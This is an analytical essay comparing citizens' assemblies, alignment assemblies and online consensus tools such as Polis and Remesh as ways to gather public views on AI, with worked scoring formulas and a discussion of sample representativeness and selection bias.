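The recommendations of these assemblies vary widely. Some are goals, with no method specified for reaching them, and some are principles to apply in many decisions. Others are rules that require or forbid certain actions, or that set up a body to enforce such requirements. Others are requests for money, staff or public programmes.

| Assembly | Goal | Principle | Rule | Spending |
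|---|---|---|---|---|
| French-speaking Switzerland | Easier career changes for people whose jobs AI affects | AI should serve people and not decide for them | Authors may refuse to let AI use their work | Long-term funding for AI research |
| Snohomish County | None reported | Humans always make the final decision | Staff disclose the use of AI in emails | Training for county staff |
| Ireland (health care) | Equal access to AI in health care | AI works alongside humans and never replaces them | A regulator licenses AI and penalises breaches | Digital infrastructure, public awareness campaigns |
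| Belgium | Several strong European AI companies | AI helps people without replacing them | The EU treats deepfakes as high-risk | More resources for universities and research centres |

Of the 19 Swiss proposals in the English text, about nine are for spending or public programmes, about eight are for rules or new bodies, and two are closer to goals. A few could fit another category. For example, a proposal to "develop and adopt protective measures" for workers counts here as a goal because it doesn't name any. None of the 19 describes a future state of society.

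The Swiss assembly's preamble contains the beginnings of a vision. Its members found an "all-AI" world unattractive, asked that people not use AI in every area of life, and wanted everyone to have the choice of not using it. Tax offices, banks and clinics, for instance, would then have to keep enough human staff for anyone who refused to deal with a machine. But no proposal provides for that choice. The nearest is a request for more money for sports clubs, scouts, theatre and dance, so that people keep meeting one another.

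The Snohomish County recommendations that KNKX and Sanford report are all about how the county uses AI now or will soon. Saintraint's summary of the Irish recommendations is similar, and the latest date in it is 2026, the deadline for a national strategy. Of the Belgian panel's nine messages, only the one on the economy raises the question of whether society might need a different basic arrangement, although in the message on work the panel says employers should use the time AI saves to improve jobs and work-life balance.

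Panels in Ireland and Belgium easily approved the principle that AI shouldn't replace people, but a version of it narrowly failed in Snohomish County. This may be because the county's version would have restricted an actual employer. One member, Jessica Rhodes, told KNKX that the county couldn't justify paying for an AI system that does people's jobs while also keeping all those people on. The Irish and Belgian panels could approve the principle without deciding who would pay for it. The panels had different members and answered different questions, so the comparison proves little, but it is consistent with the idea that more specific proposals are harder to agree on.

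### Who sets the question

The simplest explanation for the shortage of visions is that hardly anyone asked the panels for them. DemocracyNext's guide for institutions that want to run an assembly begins with choosing and defining an issue, well before members arrive. The commissioning body usually chooses an issue it has to deal with anyway. Snohomish County wanted advice on its own software, and the Irish jury, whose subject was health care, addressed its open letter to the ministers for health and enterprise.

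The Snohomish assembly's handling of environmental issues shows how much depends on the commissioning body. The National Civic League had announced that the assembly would discuss environmental considerations with experts, and members acted out a public meeting about data centres. But when Rhodes and others wanted to make environmental recommendations, facilitators steered them back to the question. Jillian Youngblood of Civic Genius told Sanford that the assembly had a "remit", the specific question it was to advise the council on. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to print them as an appendix.

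In Brussels, by contrast, the regional government and its environment agency devoted an entire assembly of about 65 residents to sustainable digital technology in autumn 2026 (Hannaert, 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*). Residents of either place might have worried about AI's energy use, but only the Brussels assembly was set up to discuss it.

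A commissioning body can also influence an assembly without ruling anything out. The EPFL AI Center organised the Swiss assembly and supplied its main speaker, who told members about Swiss AI initiatives, among other things. The assembly then asked for long-term funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. This may well have been the members' sincere view, since universities were also the institutions that survey respondents trusted most (57%). Members rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, but that rating can only reflect bias they noticed. They would probably not notice if no speaker argued for spending the money on something else, such as nurses.

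Petit and Oleart (2026), two political scientists who observed the Belgian panel, argue in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that it made citizens appear to support policies the EU had already chosen under the influence of large technology companies. They report that most of the more than 40 experts came from academia, consulting and business, and that trade unions and critical civil society groups were missing. They also report that the organisers found the members too critical of AI in the early sessions and chose different experts for the last session to "re-balance" this. If so, members came to trust AI more partly because of what the organisers wanted them to hear.

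The Belgian text doesn't fit the accusation very well. Petit and Oleart say that it pays little attention to environmental implications, but one of its nine messages is about the environment and proposes fining suppliers whose AI fails an assessment. The panel also called monopolies in AI a danger to democracy and disagreed with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which it said treats deepfakes as a low risk. Even the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU acknowledged some distance between the act and citizens' concerns in its press release, *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*. Petit and Oleart are more convincing when they say that the panel's brief took the development of AI for granted. A question can easily avoid that assumption. According to *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?*, an Australian jury had to decide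 "under which circumstances, if any" health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease.

### Whether a wider question is enough

Narrow questions may not fully explain why panels produce recommendations rather than visions. In 2023 the European Commission asked a panel of 150 people from across the EU what "vision, principles, and actions" should guide the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds, which are shared digital environments that people enter as avatars. Petit and Oleart observed this panel too. In the first session, members imagined European virtual worlds in 2050 and made collages of utopias and dystopias from magazines. They finished with 23 recommendations for the Commission, more than a quarter of them about research, innovation, development and the labour market.

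The required form of the answer seems to have influenced what panels produced more than the breadth of the question did. Each recommendation had to say who should do what and why, which left no place for a collage of life in 2050. The Swiss assembly followed the same pattern. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* introduces it with the broad question of what role we want AI to play in society, but the procedure led members from issues to objectives to proposals, and by the fourth day they were writing about task forces and unemployment insurance. Only the Belgian organisers discouraged recommendations, and their panel went furthest towards describing a different society. This is a single case, however, and the third Belgian question had a horizon of only five years.

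The panels also had little of the information they needed to form a vision. Members of the virtual worlds panel made the collages before they had learned much about the technology, and Petit and Oleart report that these early visions became the basis of the final recommendations. The Belgian members saw demonstrations of 15 AI applications, but had only three weekends to cover the future of work, tax and social security and eight other subjects. They asked for a panel on the economy alone, which could hear from economists who disagree about basic income and then compare a few complete proposals for a society with little paid work.

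National assemblies on AI as a whole remain rare. Salathé hopes to extend the Swiss process to all the country's language regions. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* presents a case for a national assembly in Britain, based on an event with 99 stakeholders who were not chosen by lottery. The commissioners of the next assembly could ask members to describe the society they want before proposing measures, then publish the description and the measures with the votes for each.

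## Alignment assemblies: finding statements that opposed groups both accept

The organisers of an alignment assembly usually look for agreement that already exists by having hundreds of people vote on one another's statements, mostly alone and online. Members of a citizens' assembly instead reach agreement by rewriting a text until enough of them can accept it. Voting takes weeks rather than months and can include far more people, but a statement can rank first without anyone having discussed it. Almost all the results so far concern present uses of AI and rules for it.

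### A question, a public and a decision-maker

The Collective Intelligence Project launched the programme in 2023 with a post titled *We should all get to decide what to do about AI*. It objected to the usual division of labour, in which technologists build, investors choose what to build, and regulators deal with the harm. The project thought this was too slow for AI and proposed "connecting the public to power", where "power" meant AI companies, their suppliers and investors, and policymakers.

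Each assembly needed a question, a public to answer it, and a decision-maker who had promised to listen, whom the project calls a "committed audience". OpenAI agreed to attend a roundtable and to consider and respond to the findings, but did not commit to adopting any of them. According to Democracy Technologies' *Can alignment assemblies bring democracy to Silicon Valley*, the project took no money from the AI companies and kept editorial control.

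The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* lists five assemblies for 2023. The first asked people from the White House's Summit for Democracy how generative AI would affect democracy. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, has said that the participants agreed more than they disagreed and all recognised deepfakes and election disinformation as short-term risks. The others were for OpenAI, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Anthropic and Creative Commons. Creative Commons, a foundation that publishes free copyright licences, wanted to know how to respond when companies train AI on work released under its licences.

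### OpenAI and the ranking of risks

Over two weeks in June 2023, 1,000 Americans said what they most wanted to ensure when it came to "making AI safe for the public". The sample matched the census on age, gender, income and region. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization Alignment Assembly Report* (2023) says the project wanted answers OpenAI could use to design evaluations, which test how a model behaves. But most people don't know what such a test involves, and Divya Siddarth, quoted in Andresen's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (2023), said you can't just ask them which evaluations they would design. So the project's staff wrote 92 statements about things a company could measure, such as whether a model pretends to be human, and participants added another 44.

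People voted through AllOurIdeas, a website that shows them two statements at a time, has them choose the one they prefer, and ranks all the statements by wins and losses. Participants had written only a third of the statements but all of the top five. The top-ranked statement was that people should fully understand AI models, because overreliance on something they don't understand is "a huge concern". The second was a call for "sufficient regulations", and the last was a call to abolish regulations and let the technology run wild.

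The project sorted the statements into 15 categories and found that human oversight, public understanding and governance had the highest average scores. Misuse came fourth, ahead of every other specific risk, and the dangers of advanced AI, such as systems taking over, came sixth. The project concluded that people care more about good governance than about any single risk. But the format makes that result more likely, because someone who fears hate speech and someone who fears hacking can both prefer "sufficient regulations" to a statement about the other's worry. "Sufficient" also leaves the amount of regulation open, so people can agree with the statement without favouring a particular law.

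The statement about overreliance was more useful because it led the project to recommend specific tests, such as measuring how often people believe a falsehood from a model compared with the same falsehood from a human source. OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation but, as Democracy Technologies points out, named no specific steps in its reply.

Before the vote, the project removed nonsense, abuse, duplicates and statements it "could not action on". As an example of the last kind, it gave the view that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all, though OpenAI could have acted on that by stopping its AI development. The final ranking therefore shows what people want from AI if companies keep building it.

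Six participants later met OpenAI staff. One feared that AI would come to make every decision better than people do, and that governments would rely on it until people lost control over their lives. "Maybe it is better, but it also scares me a lot," this participant said. Of all the reported comments, this came closest to describing a future society, and it came up in conversation rather than in the vote.

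### How Polis ranks statements

AllOurIdeas treats its voters as a single population, so a statement can rank first even if a large minority rejects it. Several of the other assemblies, including Taiwan's, used Polis, free software that takes divisions among voters into account. A participant reads a statement of up to 140 characters, chooses agree, disagree or pass, and then sees another. The organiser writes the first statements. Participants can submit more, and the organiser decides which to accept.

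Polis records votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Many cells are empty because few people vote on every statement. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes how the software groups people from this incomplete table. It fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement, then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map by principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of statements on which people differ most. People who vote alike end up close together on the map, and a clustering algorithm divides them into two to five groups. Because the groups are based on votes rather than age or party, they can reveal a division that the organiser didn't expect.

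The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, from the non-profit behind Polis, explains how the software scores a statement. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member would agree, then multiplies the estimates:

score = (agree votes in group 1 + 1) / (all votes in group 1 + 2) × (agree votes in group 2 + 1) / (all votes in group 2 + 2) × …

The added 1 and 2 set a group's estimate at 50% until its members vote, and keep a few early votes from pushing it to 0% or 100%.

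Suppose 100 AI enthusiasts and 100 sceptics all vote on three proposals. The last column shows the measure that Remesh, a commercial platform for large online discussions, uses instead of the product.

| Proposal | Enthusiasts who agree | Sceptics who agree | Overall support | Polis score | Support in the least favourable group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should release new models faster | 98 | 40 | 69% | 0.39 | 40% |
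| An outside body should test models before release | 65 | 65 | 65% | 0.42 | 65% |
| Every pupil should have an AI tutor | 100 | 45 | 72.5% | 0.45 | 45% |

Faster release has more overall support than outside testing but a lower Polis score. Polis multiplies the two groups' estimated rates of agreement, which gives 99/102 × 41/102 = 0.39 for faster release and 66/102 × 66/102 = 0.42 for outside testing. The Computational Democracy Project designed the score this way to protect against the "tyranny of the majority".

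The third proposal shows that the protection is incomplete. AI tutors get the highest score because every enthusiast supports them, even though most sceptics don't. Under Remesh's rule, the proposal would rank well below outside testing. But that rule ignores everyone outside the least favourable group, so a proposal with 65% support in both groups would tie with one that had 65% in one and 100% in the other.

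*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) also found that when groups differ in size, the score can favour a statement that most of the larger group doesn't support. For example, two statements might each have the support of 60 people out of 100, who are split into groups of 70 and 30. If 60% of each group supports the first statement, the product is 0.36. If all 30 people in the small group support the second but only 30 of the 70 in the large group do, the product is 0.43. (These figures leave out the added 1 and 2.)

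Scores also fall as the number of groups rises. A statement with 80% support in each of two groups scores about 0.64, but with the same support in each of five groups it scores about 0.33. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that the Taiwanese civic project vTaiwan ran a Polis vote on AI regulation in December 2024, in which 104 people fell into five groups. With an average of about 21 people per group, a few votes could noticeably change a statement's rank.

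### How reliable the groups are

The Computational Democracy Project itself warns that scores can vary significantly with the choice of groups. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) notes that principal component analysis was not made for yes-or-no data. Filling in a missing vote with the average also treats someone who never saw a statement as a typical voter on it.

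In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) examined 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 voters each and nearly 7 million votes in total. He found that the votes alone aren't enough to reproduce the groups in the exported results. Polis updates its map throughout a conversation and starts each calculation from the previous one, so the groups depend partly on the history of the conversation. Yet organisers, journalists and researchers often present the number of groups as a finding about the public. Gelauff advises organisers to run their own analysis after voting ends.

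He also shows how much the organiser matters. Organisers usually supply the first batch of statements in Polis, filter later ones and decide whom to invite, although Tang has described the statements as entirely participant-generated. Participants had access to fewer than half of the submitted statements. They voted on more statements when the number remaining looked manageable, so an organiser who accepts every submission may get fewer votes from each person.

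Blair and colleagues propose scoring each statement across many divisions of the participants instead of a single set of groups. Their method takes every other statement in turn, divides people into those who approve of it and those who don't, and checks how well the statement being scored does on both sides. The final score is the average over these divisions. In one version, a statement scores highly if the people who support it disagree with one another about many other things. This is close to the ordinary meaning of bridging, and it catches divisions that a two-dimensional map may hide. For example, enthusiasts and sceptics might both accept a proposal that splits employees from employers. In tests on data from French presidential elections and from Polis, missing votes affected the new scores much less than Polis's own scores.

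A randomised trial by Venkat (2024), cited by Gelauff, also gives some reason to look beyond Polis. A nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary from a different voting method than by one from Polis.

### What Taiwan's volunteers agreed on

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs announced on 25 May 2023 that it was joining the programme (*The Ministry of Digital Affairs has Partnered with the International Organization*, 2023). By 1 August, 403 people had cast 8,591 votes in its online consultation on generative AI, about 21 each, and the consultation had produced 126 statements. The ministry's *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops* lists the statements that united or divided participants. The table shortens some of these.

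| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Voters | How the ministry classed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content should have labels naming its sources | 95% | Not given | 145 | Consensus |
| Public servants need training before they use AI at work | 92% | Not given | 166 | Consensus |
| Use AI with a positive attitude and learn to use it well together | 94% | Not given | 169 | Consensus |
| AI can't replace all life skills but can make life more convenient | 94% | Not given | 37 | Consensus |
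| People exaggerate the fear of new technology and needn't understand how it works | 55% | 34% | 185 | Divergent |
| AI will lead the world into a "no-truth era" | 42% | 36% | 183 | Divergent |
| The government can be trusted to use AI in its duties | 36% | 5% | 48 | Divergent |

The first two statements call for government action. The next two were about as popular, but it's hard to think of a policy they would rule out. The last one isn't really divisive, since only 5% disagreed and 59% took neither side. That looks more like uncertainty than conflict, so a government would need to explain its plans rather than seek a compromise.

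Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs used the statements that divided participants to choose topics for two workshops. They took place on 26 August in Taipei and 2 September in Tainan, according to the ministry's *Moda Holds Deliberative Workshops to Discuss Development and Ethical Issues*. Altogether, 95 people took part. Actors first performed a play in which an office worker enters an AI-assisted picture in a photo competition and a pupil's image software gets out of hand at school. Participants then discussed how AI would affect individuals, industries and the country, and proposed responses.

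One of their main concerns was whether workers or employers would benefit from the labour that AI saves. This is a question about a future economy, but the ministry reports that discussion gradually moved from AI's effects on society to policy tools. The programme encouraged this shift by asking groups, in its second part, to sort their solutions into laws, plans and competitions.

Most of the participants were volunteers who had contributed to the Ideathon, a platform for public ideas, and more than 60% worked in digital technology or design. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs acknowledged that a similar event would need a more varied group. For its deliberative poll in March 2024, it sent 200,000 text messages to randomly selected recipients, and 447 people attended, according to the ministry's *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*.

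### From single assemblies to Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project has since turned to a recurring series, which it describes in *Global Dialogues*. Every other month, it recruits people in many countries through Prolific, the paid research site, for a 15- to 60-minute session on Remesh.

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) explains how Remesh works. The organiser can send participants information, a poll or an open question. After answering an open question in their own words, participants see some of the other answers, say whether they agree with them, and choose between two answers at a time. In a live session this takes a few minutes, and each participant then sees how many people agreed with their answer. Remesh can also be used without a live session, in which case people take part whenever they like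 but don't get this feedback.

No one can read a thousand answers, so each participant votes on only a small fraction of them. A machine-learning model predicts the missing votes, and Remesh calculates agreement from the actual and predicted votes together. A figure such as "60% agreed" is therefore partly a prediction. This presumably applies to the written reasons in the eighth dialogue, on guaranteed jobs and guaranteed income, but not to the choice between the two societies.

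The series is less closely tied to decision-makers than the assemblies were. A company, government or charity can commit to following the whole exercise or just submit a question. But the series can repeat questions to track how answers change, which a single assembly cannot do.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* combines seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Among its findings:

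- 58% trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Overall, 55% trust the chatbots and about 34% trust the companies that make them.
- 67% use AI for emotional support at least once a month, and 54% find AI companions acceptable for lonely people.
- 80.7% see AI as a valuable educational tool for children, but 87.4% fear that children will become emotionally dependent on it, and 73.1% want to discourage attachment actively.
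- 44.5% feel more certain of their beliefs after talking to AI, and 4.8% feel less certain.
- 53% think AI will improve the well-being of their community, but 55% think it will make good jobs harder to find.

People who take part in paid online research may well use AI more than their neighbours, which would raise several of these figures. The answers about children are the most useful to a company, since they support a tutor that teaches well but doesn't try to become a friend. Only the last item is about the future, and it records whether people expect good jobs to disappear, not whether they would welcome a society that needed fewer of them.

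### Language models as drafters

Polis and Remesh can find popular statements, but those statements still have to be turned into a policy. Konya and colleagues used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to do this. As part of an OpenAI programme on public input, they wrote guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. Each set took about two weeks, involved more than 1,500 Americans and cost about $10,000.

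First, 200 to 300 people learned about the issue and answered open questions on Remesh. The software found the answers with the highest support in whichever demographic group supported them least, with groups defined by age, gender, religion, race and party. GPT-4 summarised these answers and drafted 30 to 40 clauses. For each clause, it then looked for the answer that best supported it and estimated the strength of that support from 0 to 1. The clause's score was this estimate multiplied by the answer's lowest support in any group. For example, a clause about linking to reputable medical sources scored 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

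The organisers chose 7 to 15 clauses from the list, asked experts to improve them, and revised them after a second public session. About 1,000 people then voted on the guidelines. Support was 75% for the medical guidelines, 78% for those on vaccines and 81% for those on wars, and at least 70% in every demographic group measured.

Those figures are high, but voters weren't choosing between rival guidelines. The guidelines might have lost to a different draft, just as the ban in the AI Policy Institute's poll lost to mandatory standards. GPT-4 also scored how well the evidence supported clauses it had written, so the score is not an independent check, although the organisers could read the evidence. Some important content came from experts. For example, a doctor's comment led to a clause that ranks medical sources from society guidelines down to individual doctors' opinions, an order the public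 could approve but probably wouldn't have produced.

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024, drafted statements for small groups. Each member wrote an opinion on a political question. The system used these opinions to write several candidate statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward those with the broadest predicted appeal. Members criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to ones by human mediators, and their opinions tended to converge. Polis can only rank sentences that someone has already submitted, whereas a drafting system can add a qualification that wins over people who would have rejected the original. It can also win them over by removing whatever they objected to, but this may remove the most important part of the statement.

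### Whether bridging rewards bland statements

The most common objection to bridging is that it rewards statements too vague to offend anyone. Plenty of evidence supports this. For example, *Recursive Public*, the report of an online exercise on AI governance, found firm consensus (at least 70% agreement) on 307 of 389 statements. Readers learn little about a statement from knowing that it was among the four-fifths that reached consensus. The participants had also recruited one another, so they may have been unusually like-minded.

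Vague statements would still win under a better formula for comparing groups. Nearly everyone who thinks courts should make AI companies pay for harm also thinks the companies should be accountable, but many people accept accountability without accepting lawsuits. The vaguer statement will therefore get at least as much agreement in every group and win under both Polis's rule and Remesh's. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) argues that a measure of consensus should account for how much an issue matters, so that popular but marginal points don't crowd out important ones. This would remove trivia but keep "AI should benefit everyone," because it is about something important.

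Opposed groups can also agree on specific rules. Under one guideline from Konya and colleagues, an AI assistant should trust medical journals over pharmaceutical companies when they conflict. Under another, it must not tell users that they may be dying, except to urge them to call emergency services. Both are specific enough for developers to follow, and the vaccine guidelines as a whole had at least 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. The guidelines are probably this precise because the questions were narrow and experts edited the results. "How should an assistant answer a question about vaccines?" leaves much less room for generalities than "What kind of society do you want?", so blandness is likely to be a greater problem for visions of society than for product rules.

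A second objection is that bridging discards real disagreements. In Anthropic's assembly, 56% wanted AI to prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and 25% did not, while 58% supported a statement about correcting historical injustices and 27% opposed it. Democracy Technologies reports that both statements were left out of the principles because the groups Polis identified were divided over them. A simple majority vote would have included both. Requiring wider support is defensible for rules that apply to everyone, much as many countries require more than a simple majority to change their constitutions. But an AI model will still face questions about injustice, and if the public's principles don't cover them, the developer will decide how it answers. Konya and colleagues admit that their process doesn't directly handle cases where people disagree but a decision still has to be made,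 and they suggest counting overall approval instead.

Defenders of bridging reply that it finds agreement that majority voting misses. In the example of enthusiasts and sceptics, a majority vote ranks faster release above outside testing, even though testing is the only proposal that most people on both sides support. This kind of finding can be valuable even when unsurprising, because publishing it could give rivals the common knowledge they need to coordinate. But it would help only if they meant the same thing by the words they agreed on.

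Organisers could check this by asking the supporters of a popular statement to choose between two policies that it allows. Taiwan's workshops came close to this. In the online vote, 95% wanted AI-generated content to name its sources. When workshop groups discussed how to trace the data behind such content, most wanted clearly defined rules, and a few thought tracing was unnecessary.

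## Whom the participants represent

We can learn about a wider public from a poll, an interview study or an assembly only if the participants can speak for people who did not take part. Organisers often claim this by calling their participants representative, but the word has three meanings. Participants may match the population in traits such as age, sex and education. They may match it in opinions. Or they may include someone who will make each of the main arguments, even if the share of participants on each side differs from the population's.

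A group can match the population's demographics without matching its opinions. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) describes a project in which Americans set objectives for how AI models should answer questions about mental health. The organisers recruited participants through Prolific and matched US adults on gender, age and party to within 4 percentage points. Yet only 19% of the participants were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52% in a 2023 Pew survey. The sample probably still included the main arguments, since almost a fifth of the participants were worried.

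Which test matters depends on how the results will be used. Anyone who quotes a percentage as public opinion needs a sample that matches the public's opinions, whereas a company that wants a list of objections to its product needs only participants who will raise the relevant arguments. Matching the public's traits is mostly a way to achieve one of these goals, though it has some value of its own, because people may trust an assembly more if they see people like themselves in it.

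Small panels can miss an argument. A random panel of 40 has a 13% chance of including nobody who holds a view shared by 5% of the country, and a 45% chance if only 2% share it. Organisers can fill these gaps by inviting speakers. Petit and Oleart were in effect applying the third test when they complained that trade unions were missing from the Belgian panel's experts. The magic-wand interviews almost certainly contain every common argument about AI, but we can't tell from them how many people accept each one.

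### Why a bigger sample may not help

Even a random draw can by chance include too many people of one kind. The margin of error describes the likely size of this error. If half of a random sample gives some answer, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 / n), where n is the number of people in the sample. This is about 15.5 percentage points for 40 people and 3.1 for 1,000. An assembly of 40 could therefore vote 26 to 14 for a proposal even if the public was evenly split before the assembly met.

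For the 80,508 people in the magic-wand interviews, the formula gives a margin of error of 0.35 points. But the formula assumes random selection, and Anthropic interviewed Claude users who volunteered. We can infer nothing from the 0.35 points about people who don't use Claude, and little about users who ignored the invitation. The problem is selection bias, which arises when the people who take part differ from those who don't. A larger sample does not reduce it. Suppose half of Claude's users are enthusiastic about AI, and 2% of the enthusiasts accept the invitation but only 1% of the others do. Two-thirds of the interviewees will then be enthusiasts, whether there are 800 or 80,000.

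Vaccination surveys show how large selection bias can be, because official records provide the true figure. In India in 2021, two surveys overestimated the share of adults who had received a first dose of a Covid vaccine. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found an average error of 37% in the larger survey, which typically had 25,000 respondents, and 14% in the smaller one, which had 2,700. The larger survey also had the narrower margin of error, so it was more misleading to anyone who relied on that margin. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found a similar problem in the United States. No such records exist for people's hopes for AI, so surveys of them can't be checked this way.

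How much selection bias matters also depends on the question. In the Public Record survey, Anthropic found that 46% of people who used AI daily at work worried about becoming unable to think for themselves, compared with 62% of those who never used it at work. But 74% of the heaviest users wanted the government involved in AI, close to the 71% among all Americans. A study of AI users alone would therefore understate this worry but be about right on support for government involvement. The Public Record's stated margin of error is 0.6 points, but this too covers only random error. The respondents came from YouGov's online panel, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the survey covers people who stay offline.

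People who volunteer for research involving AI may like AI more than others do. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) asked people whether they would join a survey panel that combines humans and AI. Those who said they would were more favourable to AI (an average of 3.63, against 3.13) and were more often men. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) finds participants for its Global Dialogues through Prolific, whose members mostly join by word of mouth, including on social media, according to *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024). Organisers could measure at least part of this bias by asking Pew's question about concern and excitement, as *Chain of Alignment* did, and then give more weight to the answers of worried participants.

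### Scoring a sample against the world

Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, propose a score for how well a sample matches a population's traits. For each group, they take the gap between its share of the sample and its share of the population. They add up the gaps, halve the total and subtract it from 1:

index = 1 − ½ × (|sample share − population share| for group 1 + the same for group 2 + …)

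Halving the total keeps each misplaced person from being counted twice, since every surplus in one group is a shortage in another. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

For example, suppose three regions have 50%, 30% and 20% of a population, but 20%, 30% and 50% of a sample. The gaps are 30, 0 and 30 points, half their sum is 30 points, and the score is 0.70. An analyst can correct the imbalance by weighting, which here means counting each answer from the first region 2.5 times and each answer from the third 0.4 times. But this makes the result depend heavily on the few people from the first region. The loss of precision is called the design effect. To calculate it, the analyst squares each group's population share, divides by its sample share, and adds up the results:

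0.5²/0.2 + 0.3²/0.3 + 0.2²/0.5 = 1.63

If the sample had 1,000 people, the weighted answers would be only as precise as those of about 613 people in a well-balanced sample (1,000 / 1.63).

CIP's *Methodology* explains that a sample loses much more precision when it has too few people from a group than when it has too many. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of a population but 1% of a sample of 1,000. The score is 0.91, and after weighting, the sample is as precise as one of about 550 people. If the minority instead makes up 1% of the population and 10% of the sample, the score is the same, but the weighted sample is as precise as one of about 917.

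The table gives average scores that CIP has published for the Global Dialogues and for the World Values Survey, a much larger academic survey that began in 1981.

| What the score compares | Global Dialogues | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Continent | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Age group | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Urban or rural home | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Country | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Country, gender and age together | 0.34 | 0.20 |

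The low score in the last row is partly unavoidable. There are 2,699 combinations of country, gender and age, so even an ideal sample of 1,000 people would score only about 0.79, but the Dialogues score less than half of that. Hadfield and Konya calculate that after weighting by these combinations, a typical round is only as precise as a sample of 189 people, which raises the margin of error from about 3 points to about 7. Weighting also can't correct for combinations that have no participants.

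The urban and rural score is probably more worrying. With only two categories, a score of 0.63 means that the urban share is 37 points too high and the rural share 37 points too low. A result that the Dialogues present as global therefore mainly reflects the views of people in towns and cities.

Hadfield and Konya state that the World Values Survey uses probability sampling, in which chance decides whom the interviewers approach, while the Dialogues recruit online without it. CIP therefore has the two surveys the wrong way round when it concludes from comparing them that "deliberate design outperforms convenience sampling". The World Values Survey scores lower mainly because it covers fewer countries. The index depends only on who is in a sample, not on how they were recruited, so a thousand randomly chosen Nigerians and a thousand Nigerian Prolific members of the same ages and genders would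 score the same. Hadfield and Konya acknowledge that a sample with a high score can still give biased answers. For the sample in *Chain of Alignment*, the formula gives 0.94 for age but only about 0.66 for opinions of AI.

Both creators of the index have ties to the survey it rates. Hadfield's address is at CIP, and Konya co-founded Remesh, the platform the Dialogues use. These ties don't seem to have made the rating lenient, since any score below 0.4 is "poor" on the paper's scale.

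The index counts every person in the world equally. Hadfield and Konya call this a normative choice and suggest that a survey on governing AI might instead weight countries by their AI capability or regulatory influence. This would presumably give Americans and Chinese a large share of the weight. Such weighting might suit a question about which rules are likely to work, but it is harder to defend for a vision of a future society, because people everywhere would have to live in that society.

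### What a lottery can and cannot correct

Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues point out in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (2021) that the quotas that make a citizens' assembly resemble the population conflict with another aim of a lottery, giving everybody the same chance. Suppose half the population has a degree, and 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates volunteer for 20 seats. To fill ten seats from each group, the organisers must give each non-graduate a 50% chance and each graduate a 12.5% chance.

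Organisers can still avoid making volunteers' chances of selection more unequal than the quotas require. Older software picked members one at a time and tried to avoid choices that would make a quota impossible to meet later. Flanigan and colleagues tested one such program on ten real groups of volunteers. In the largest, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 seats, an average chance of 6.4%, but the program gave the least likely volunteer a chance of 0.03% at most. People with several traits that were common among the volunteers had especially low chances. The replacement, Leximin, makes the lowest chance as high as the quotas allow, then does the same for the next lowest, and so on. It raised the lowest chance in that group to 2.6%.

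Leximin chooses from a small number of possible panels, so some volunteers may nearly always appear together, and others never. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, instead choose at random from all the panels that meet the quotas. In effect, their program draws panels at random until one meets the quotas, with shortcuts that make this feasible. Volunteers' chances of selection are less equal than under Leximin, but the panels tend to contain more varied combinations of traits. This matters because quotas usually apply to one trait at a time. As *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out, the right shares of women and of young people don't guarantee the right share of young women. A panel of 20 women over 40 and 20 men under 40 could satisfy both quotas without including any young women.

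A program can select only from people who volunteered. Flanigan and colleagues put typical response rates at 2% to 5%. For the Swiss assembly on AI, 2.5% of the people invited were interested and free. The second lottery corrected for education, among other traits, but people who find AI interesting may have been more likely to volunteer at every level of education. A quota for views on AI would have helped, but the organisers would have needed a better survey to set it, because only about a tenth of the people invited answered their questionnaire.

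Organisers can also make it easier for people to accept an invitation. The EU-funded project EU-CIEMBLY recommends childcare, transport and digital training, according to CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens' assemblies* (2026). The project focuses particularly on people who belong to several marginalised groups at once. One of its pilots is a separate assembly for people across Europe affected by housing insecurity. By design, such a group doesn't match Europe's population, but it can develop arguments that one or two such people on an ordinary panel might not get across.

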